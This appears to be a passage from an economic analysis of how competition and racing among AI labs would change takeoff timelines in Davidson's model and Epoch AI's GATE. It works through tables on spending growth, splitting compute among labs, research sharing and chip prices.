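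Wachter and Wachter ask what companies must believe about AI to spend so much on it. In their model, a company invests until the last dollar just earns its required return, so the size of an investment surge indicates how much more productive the company expects its capital to become. They find that the spending projected for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That rise alone would add a total of around 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. This would be a large effect for one technology, but it is far smaller than in GATE's default run, where the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 alone. Judging by their budgets, investors expect AI to be very valuable but are not counting on a boom like GATE's.

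### Racing or responding to profit

Inferring how optimistic companies are about AI from their spending works only if they aren't racing each other. A company that spends partly to beat its rivals will accept a lower return, so its budget makes it look more optimistic than it is.

The level of spending alone doesn't show whether firms are racing. In the earlier example of one investment decision, firms that captured the full value of their investment spent $100 billion, and firms in a winner-take-all contest spent $400 billion. But on the same curve, firms that weren't racing would also spend $400 billion if AI were worth twice as much.

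A better test is how a company responds when a rival announces a big new data centre. The rival's extra capacity will make chips more expensive and AI services cheaper, which in an ordinary market gives the company reason to cut back, whereas in a close race it has reason to speed up. But the response can be hard to interpret, because the announcement may also be evidence of higher demand. If Amazon doubles its orders, Google may conclude that customers want more AI and double its own, whether or not it cares about beating Amazon.

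Researchers therefore need events that hold back one company for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a fire, a failed delivery or an export ban. Microsoft's late deliveries in October are an example. Meta raised the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion in the same reporting season, as one would expect if it were picking up business that Microsoft couldn't serve. But the increase is small compared with Meta's budget of at least $135 billion, and Meta may have had other reasons. Researchers would need many such events to establish a pattern.

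In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The deal looks unlike a race, since a developer that expected the winner to take everything would hesitate to equip a competitor. However, the race models also predict that a developer that has fallen far behind will give up, and renting out its chips then makes sense.

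Anthropic's own statements, however, suggest that competition affects its decisions. Mowshowitz reads its filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow frontier development alone, but open to doing so if the whole industry does. A company that cared only about prices and costs would have no reason to wait for its rivals to slow down too. Still, companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a securities filing, so this is weaker evidence than a change in spending would be.

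Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also complicates the assumption that every developer maximises profit. It says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. If that duty influences Anthropic's budget, the company will spend some money for reasons other than racing rivals or expected profit.

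## Putting several firms into the two takeoff models

Spending data can't yet distinguish racing from ordinary profit-seeking, but the two takeoff models can show how much the difference would matter. The calculations below use the published inputs of Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, but they are this report's own.

### Faster or slower growth in spending

Davidson calculates that crossing 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) would take about nine years without AI automation. One of the four comes from giving the largest training run a larger share of the world's computing power, and the other three come from software, chips and total spending together. Competing firms might make total spending grow at half or twice his rate of 22% a year. The table gives the takeoff duration in years.

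| Growth in spending on computation | Davidson's constant rates for software and chips | Chips improve faster as research accumulates | Growth in research spending halves or doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10.6 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| 22% | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 44% | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

In the first column of results, only spending on computation changes. The second column also has growth in cumulative hardware research starting at 5% a year and then speeding up, which Davidson describes but leaves out of his calculation. In the last column, firms treat research like chips, so software research grows at 12.5%, 25% or 50% a year and hardware research at 8.5%, 17% or 34%.

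If firms are cautious, the growth of research matters more than the growth of chip spending. Halving the growth of chip spending adds about a year to the 7.6 years, and halving the growth of research adds another two and a half years. If firms are bold, the two contribute about equally.

AI automation would shrink all these differences. Davidson estimates that automation makes takeoff 2.5 times faster, and dividing the first column by 2.5 gives 4.3, 3.6 and 2.8 years.

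Firms also can't sustain a doubled growth rate for long. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending in 2026 at almost 1% of gross world product (GWP), and Davidson caps spending on computation at 10%. Starting from 1%, spending that grew at 44% a year would reach the cap in five to six years and then grow only as fast as the economy. The 7.0 years in the table would become about 8, so a race that doubled the growth rate would save one year instead of two. If spending had already risen above 1% of GWP before takeoff began, the race would save even less time.

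### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose competition instead makes firms double their spending on computation once, before takeoff, and then return to the old growth rate. The largest run grows by an extra 0.3 OOMs, which would otherwise take about 0.9 years at 0.33 OOMs a year. AI therefore reaches both the 20% mark and the 100% mark about 0.9 years earlier, and takeoff lasts just as long.

The duration stays exactly the same only if effective compute grows equally fast at both marks. The growth rates may differ, because the fraction going to the largest run could still be rising at the 20% mark and have stopped rising by the 100% mark. If the fraction were rising 72% a year at the 20% mark, the doubling would bring that mark forward by less than six months and the 100% mark forward by 0.9 years, making takeoff about five months shorter.

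By contrast, a one-off doubling of research spending that permanently raises the budget makes technology improve faster for years, because progress depends on all the research done so far. If annual hardware research doubled at the 20% mark and then grew at 17% as before, takeoff would shorten from 7.6 to 6.1 years. Davidson thought this jump plausible but left it out, partly because he doubted that the field could use so much money productively.

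Early spending can also make takeoff longer. For example, AI might be two orders of magnitude short of the 20% mark, and the fraction might be able to rise tenfold before or after AI reaches it.

| When labs enlarge the largest run | Years until 20% | Takeoff duration (years) | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 20% mark | 3.0 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| After the 20% mark | 6.1 | 9.1 | 15.2 |

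A race to build the biggest possible system today would look like the first row, with takeoff starting three years sooner and lasting three years longer. The arrival date doesn't change in this calculation, but automation would probably make it earlier, because AI that can do 20% of tasks would have three more years to help with research. Davidson finds a similar trade-off when he varies the gap between the two marks. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a slower takeoff comes with an earlier arrival.

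The effect is proportionally larger when the gap is small. With a gap of 2 OOMs instead of 4, takeoff lasts 3 years if labs still have room to enlarge the largest run and 6 if they have used it up. Davidson attributes most of his takeoffs of under a year to a small gap combined with plenty of this room, or to AI that has already automated much of AI research. A race in the years before takeoff would therefore make some of his fastest scenarios less likely.

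### Letting revenue set the growth rate

The growth rates so far have been assumptions, and a simple way to replace them is to let AI companies spend all their revenue on computation. Davidson values the work that AI could do at the 20% mark at about $10 trillion a year, and the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion. If companies collect a tenth of the value, their spending rises from $1 trillion at the start of takeoff to $5 trillion at the end. That is 0.7 OOMs, so software and chips have to supply the other 2.3. At Davidson's constant rates for both, takeoff lasts 9.8 years, close to the 9.1 years under his own schedule.

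The share that companies capture barely affects this result as long as it stays constant. If they captured a twentieth, they would go from $0.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, which is the same 0.7 OOMs. They would reach both marks later, but takeoff would still last 9.8 years.

A changing share does affect the duration:

| Captured share during takeoff | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 8.5 |
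| Stays at 10% | 9.8 |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 11.1 |

The last row would result if price competition got fiercer as rivals caught up, and the first would result if one company gradually took over the market. A takeoff model therefore has to include how competition changes as AI improves, which is harder to estimate than how competitive the market is today.

This rule leaves out investors, who can pay for chips years before any revenue arrives. It also assumes that customers start paying as soon as AI can do a task. If they adopted it slowly, spending would lag, and both marks would come later.

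### Dividing computing power among labs

Both takeoff models have one largest training run and one level of software for the whole world. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a single production function for software research, and every developer can use the results of that research. Splitting the industry into several labs changes what a dollar of total spending achieves.

Suppose a second lab of equal size enters, doubling total spending, and the two labs share nothing. Splitting the doubled spending between them leaves each with the same training resources the first lab had before, so the largest training run is no bigger and the dates of both milestones stay the same.

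This table uses the investment curve from the earlier example, on which a planner spends $100 billion, to show the combined effect of competition and dividing investment among firms. The planner can put all of its money into one system. The firms are equal in size and share nothing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Number of firms | Total, firms holding back to keep prices up | Each firm | Total, winner collects the full value | Each firm |
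|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 56 | 28 | 225 | 113 |
| 3 | 69 | 23 | 278 | 93 |
| 5 | 81 | 16 | 324 | 65 |

Total investment always rises with the number of firms, but the largest single budget peaks at two firms. In a winner-take-all contest, five firms together spend more than three times as much as the planner, but each spends only 65% as much. I think this is the main reason to be careful with the claim that racing speeds up takeoff. Total spending is the wrong measure unless the labs pool what they learn. The exact numbers depend on this curve, and if returns diminished less steeply, competition would raise the largest budget more.

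Real labs are unequal. By Epoch AI's tentative estimates, OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 0.6–0.7 million, while the frontier labs at Google and Meta together used roughly 15% of a world total of about 16 million. Adding these up, a merger of all five would have had about 3.4 times as much as OpenAI alone, a gain of 0.5 OOMs. That is worth 1.6 years at the pace of Davidson's sum, or four months at the recent pace. (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* now tracks these five developers' computing power, so a modeller could update the figures.)

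*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same point about merging Western projects. Combining their computing power might speed up development, but China might respond by centralising too, and a single project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

If the number of labs stays the same, dividing the world's computing power among them mostly delays both milestones equally. The exception is that it limits how large a share the largest run can take. Davidson lets that run grow until it takes 10% of a year's computation worldwide, but a lab with an eighth of the world's chips would use only about 4% even if it put all of them into one four-month run. If the largest run took 1% at the 20% mark and no lab grew beyond an eighth of the chips, takeoff would last 10.3 years instead of 9.1.

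Consolidation during takeoff has the opposite effect. If five equal labs merged into one between the two marks, the largest run would gain an extra 0.7 OOMs, and takeoff would be about two years shorter than with a constant number of labs. It would be shorter because it would start later, since five separate labs would take longer to reach the 20% mark.

### Shared methods, repeated work and chip prices

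Labs can divide their chips and still share ideas. Most of them buy chips from the same few suppliers, so hardware research benefits nearly all of them. Software is easier to keep secret. If two equal labs stopped sharing new methods at the 20% mark, each would build on only half of the new research, and takeoff in Davidson's calculation would lengthen from 9.1 to 10.1 years, or to 11.4 years with five labs. Labs that had always kept their methods secret would start from worse software, which would delay both marks.

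However, sharing also weakens the reason to spend. In Gan's model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the pace they would choose together, because no lab can get ahead and each takes into account all the danger its research adds. Gan notes that actual releases fall short of this. A delay before publication gives the lab a head start, which restores part of the incentive to race. Progress would be fastest if rivals learned from each other, but slowly enough that research was still worth funding.

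Repeated work lies between the two. If two labs double the industry's research but each repeats half of the other's work, useful research rises by only 50%. Davidson's sensitivity test suggests that this could matter a good deal, because the third most important input for takeoff speed is how much progress speeds up when research effort doubles. Competition could change that input even if spending stayed the same.

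Rivals also bid against each other for chips. Davidson's growth rates exclude price rises, so if a race raised dollar spending by 44% a year but chip supply and quality followed his schedule, takeoff would still last 9.1 years. If half of the extra growth bought real computing power, takeoff would last 7.9 years. GATE's cost curve limits the gain more. With its default starting values, doubling world chip spending from $200 billion to $400 billion in the first year buys only 26% more chips, an increase of 0.1 OOMs instead of the 0.3 expected at constant prices.

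### Buying one more chip in GATE

GATE's planner and a profit-seeking firm both buy chips until the last one is only just worth its cost. The planner's condition is:

cost of making the last chip = sum over future years of (extra world output + savings on everyone's later chip orders) / (1 + required return)^years

A firm's condition has the same form:

price of the last chip + rise in the bill for its other chips = sum over future years of (extra revenue for the firm + savings on its own later orders) / (1 + cost of capital)^years

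(The required return in *GATE* changes with economic growth, so treating it as constant is a simplification.)

The firm counts sales taken from rivals as extra revenue and subtracts what it loses when its new capacity lowers the price of its existing services, but it ignores customers' gains beyond what they pay. A hypothetical data centre that costs $10 billion shows how the two conditions can give different results. All amounts are present values in billions of dollars.

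| Effect of the data centre | Planner counts | Firm counts |
|---|---|---|
| New services, at the price customers pay | 6 | 6 |
| Customers' gains above that price | 5 | 0 |
| Methods that rivals copy, and cheaper chips for others later | 3 | 0 |
| Sales taken from rivals | 0 | 4 |
| Lower prices on the firm's existing services | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

The planner builds the data centre, but the firm doesn't. If the firm could take $6 billion of sales from rivals, it would build too. If customers' extra gains and the copied methods were worth only $1 billion each, the planner's total would be $8 billion, which is less than the data centre's cost to society, but a firm that could take $6 billion of sales from rivals would still build it.

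The cost of capital matters more for training than for serving customers. Chips in GATE wear out at 30% a year, so a firm that needs a 15% return values the income from serving customers only 13% less than a planner that needs 9%. Training adds to a total that never wears out, so the firm values it 40% less than the planner does.

A short lead cuts it much further. If rivals match the new system after a year and competition then removes the profit, the firm collects the benefits for one year instead of forever. At a 15% cost of capital, that is worth about 8% of what the planner counts. The planner buys chips in 2025 mainly for training and to make later orders cheaper, so the firm's condition differs most from the planner's at the start.

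In the earlier rough calculation, a captured share of 10% on both chips and research cut GATE's first-year budget from 24% of GWP to 1.3%. The effect on technology is smaller than the effect on spending. If the whole budget were spent on chips, the firms would buy 56% fewer than the planner, a loss of 0.35 OOMs. Their research budget would fall by 93%, but research would advance only 31% more slowly.

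Both changes delay full automation. Their effect on takeoff duration is less clear, because slower research lengthens takeoff, but firms that start at 1.3% of GWP can still raise their spending later, which shortens it. Raising spending from 1.3% to 24% of GWP during takeoff would add 0.35 OOMs of chips if it took a single year like GATE's first, and up to 1.3 OOMs if it was gradual enough for chip prices to stay normal. GATE's gap from 20% to 100% automation is about 5.3 OOMs, so late spending could make takeoff 7% to 24% shorter if everything else grew at the same rate.

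Large buyers have another reason to hold back, because each extra chip they order raises the price of all the others they buy. At GATE's starting values, and if chipmakers charge what the last chip costs to make, a firm that bought the world's entire output would treat one more chip as costing 3.2 times its price. For one of five equal buyers, the figure would be 1.4 times. Neither the planner nor a small firm counts this extra cost.

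### Mutual best responses

With several firms, GATE's program would have to find a set of plans in which each firm's plan is the best reply to the others. Mathematicians call this a fixed point because recalculating every firm's best reply leaves the plans unchanged.

An example of the procedure has two firms on the earlier investment curve. Both want to keep prices up, and the first firm starts by assuming it has no rival.

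| Step | Who replies | Best investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First firm, expecting no rival | 25.0 |
| 2 | Second firm, expecting 25.0 | 28.7 |
| 3 | First firm, expecting 28.7 | 28.0 |
| 4 | Second firm, expecting 28.0 | 28.1 |

The firms' replies to each other converge at $28.1 billion each. Their joint profit would be highest if they invested $25 billion between them, and welfare would be highest at $100 billion, but no step maximises either.

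This example settles quickly because each firm chooses one number and reacts only slightly to the other firm's choice. Gan reduces a race among three labs to a single equation by making them identical and having each choose one research share for the whole period. Modeling several firms in GATE would be harder. The model tracks six basic quantities, including the stock of chips, the level of software and the training total. If each of five labs had its own version of those three, the model would have to track 18 quantities. A lab that chose its chip purchases, software research and split between training and customers for each of 160 years would be choosing 480 numbers.

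Modern computers can handle plans of that size. Deciding what firms know about each other is harder. If all of them fix their plans at the start, as GATE's planner does, no firm can punish a rival for speeding up, or slow down once it has a clear lead. If they can react, each needs a plan for every position the race might reach, and there may be more than one equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed. A program that stopped at the first fixed point it found might produce a fast or slow takeoff depending on its starting guess.

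Davidson's model would be easier to convert, because it moves forward one step at a time and nobody in it plans ahead. A modeller could replace each growth rate with a rule based on last year's profits, though the firms, like Davidson's investors, would then not plan ahead.

Either conversion needs at least five further assumptions:

- **Number of firms.** On the investment curve, going from one firm to two raises the largest budget and going from two to five lowers it.
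- **Pricing.** The modeller must decide how far above the cost of running AI firms can charge. Gui and Dai find that a dominant developer whose profits are highly concentrated has a stronger incentive to expand, which means that pricing affects investment as well as use.
- **Spillovers.** The time it takes rivals to copy a method determines both how long a lead lasts and how much work labs repeat.
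- **Entry and exit.** A fixed number of labs rules out consolidation, which is one of the few ways competition could shorten takeoff substantially. Free entry could bring in more labs than a planner would want, as it did in the race model.
- **Finance.** A firm that can borrow against future profits can spend before takeoff. One that depends on current revenue will do most of its spending later.

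These choices also interact. Easy copying lowers prices and profits, which makes lenders cautious, and their caution pushes weaker labs out of the market. The calculations above miss such effects because they change one choice at a time.

### Which way each change pushes

The table compares each change with the model's own baseline. Davidson's baseline is a fixed schedule of spending growth with one largest run. GATE's is a planner who spends heavily from the first year and lets everyone use the results. The GATE columns are less certain because they come from the model's equations, without new runs of the program.

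| Change | Davidson: arrival date | Davidson: takeoff duration | GATE: arrival date | GATE: takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry makes spending grow faster during takeoff | Earlier | Shorter | Slightly earlier | Slightly shorter |
| Firms raise chip spending once, before takeoff | Earlier | Same or slightly shorter | Slightly earlier | Little change |
| Labs enlarge the largest run before takeoff instead of during it | Same or earlier | Longer | Little change, because the planner already spends early | Little change |
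| Firms capture a small but constant share of AI's value | Later | Little change | Later | Unclear |
| The captured share falls during takeoff | Later | Longer | Later | Longer |
| A fixed number of labs divide the chips and share nothing | Later | Same or longer | Later | Same or longer |
| Labs merge or drop out during takeoff | Same or later | Shorter | Same or later | Shorter |
| Labs wait to copy each other's early results | Later | Shorter | Later | Shorter |
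| Labs repeat more of each other's research | Later | Longer | Later | Longer |
| Rivals bid up chip prices | Cancels part of any gain from extra spending | Cancels part of any gain from extra spending | Already in the cost curve | Already in the cost curve |
| Large buyers order fewer chips to keep prices down | Later | Longer if it slows spending growth | Later | Unclear |
| Lenders hold back until AI is clearly profitable | Later | Shorter | Later | Shorter |
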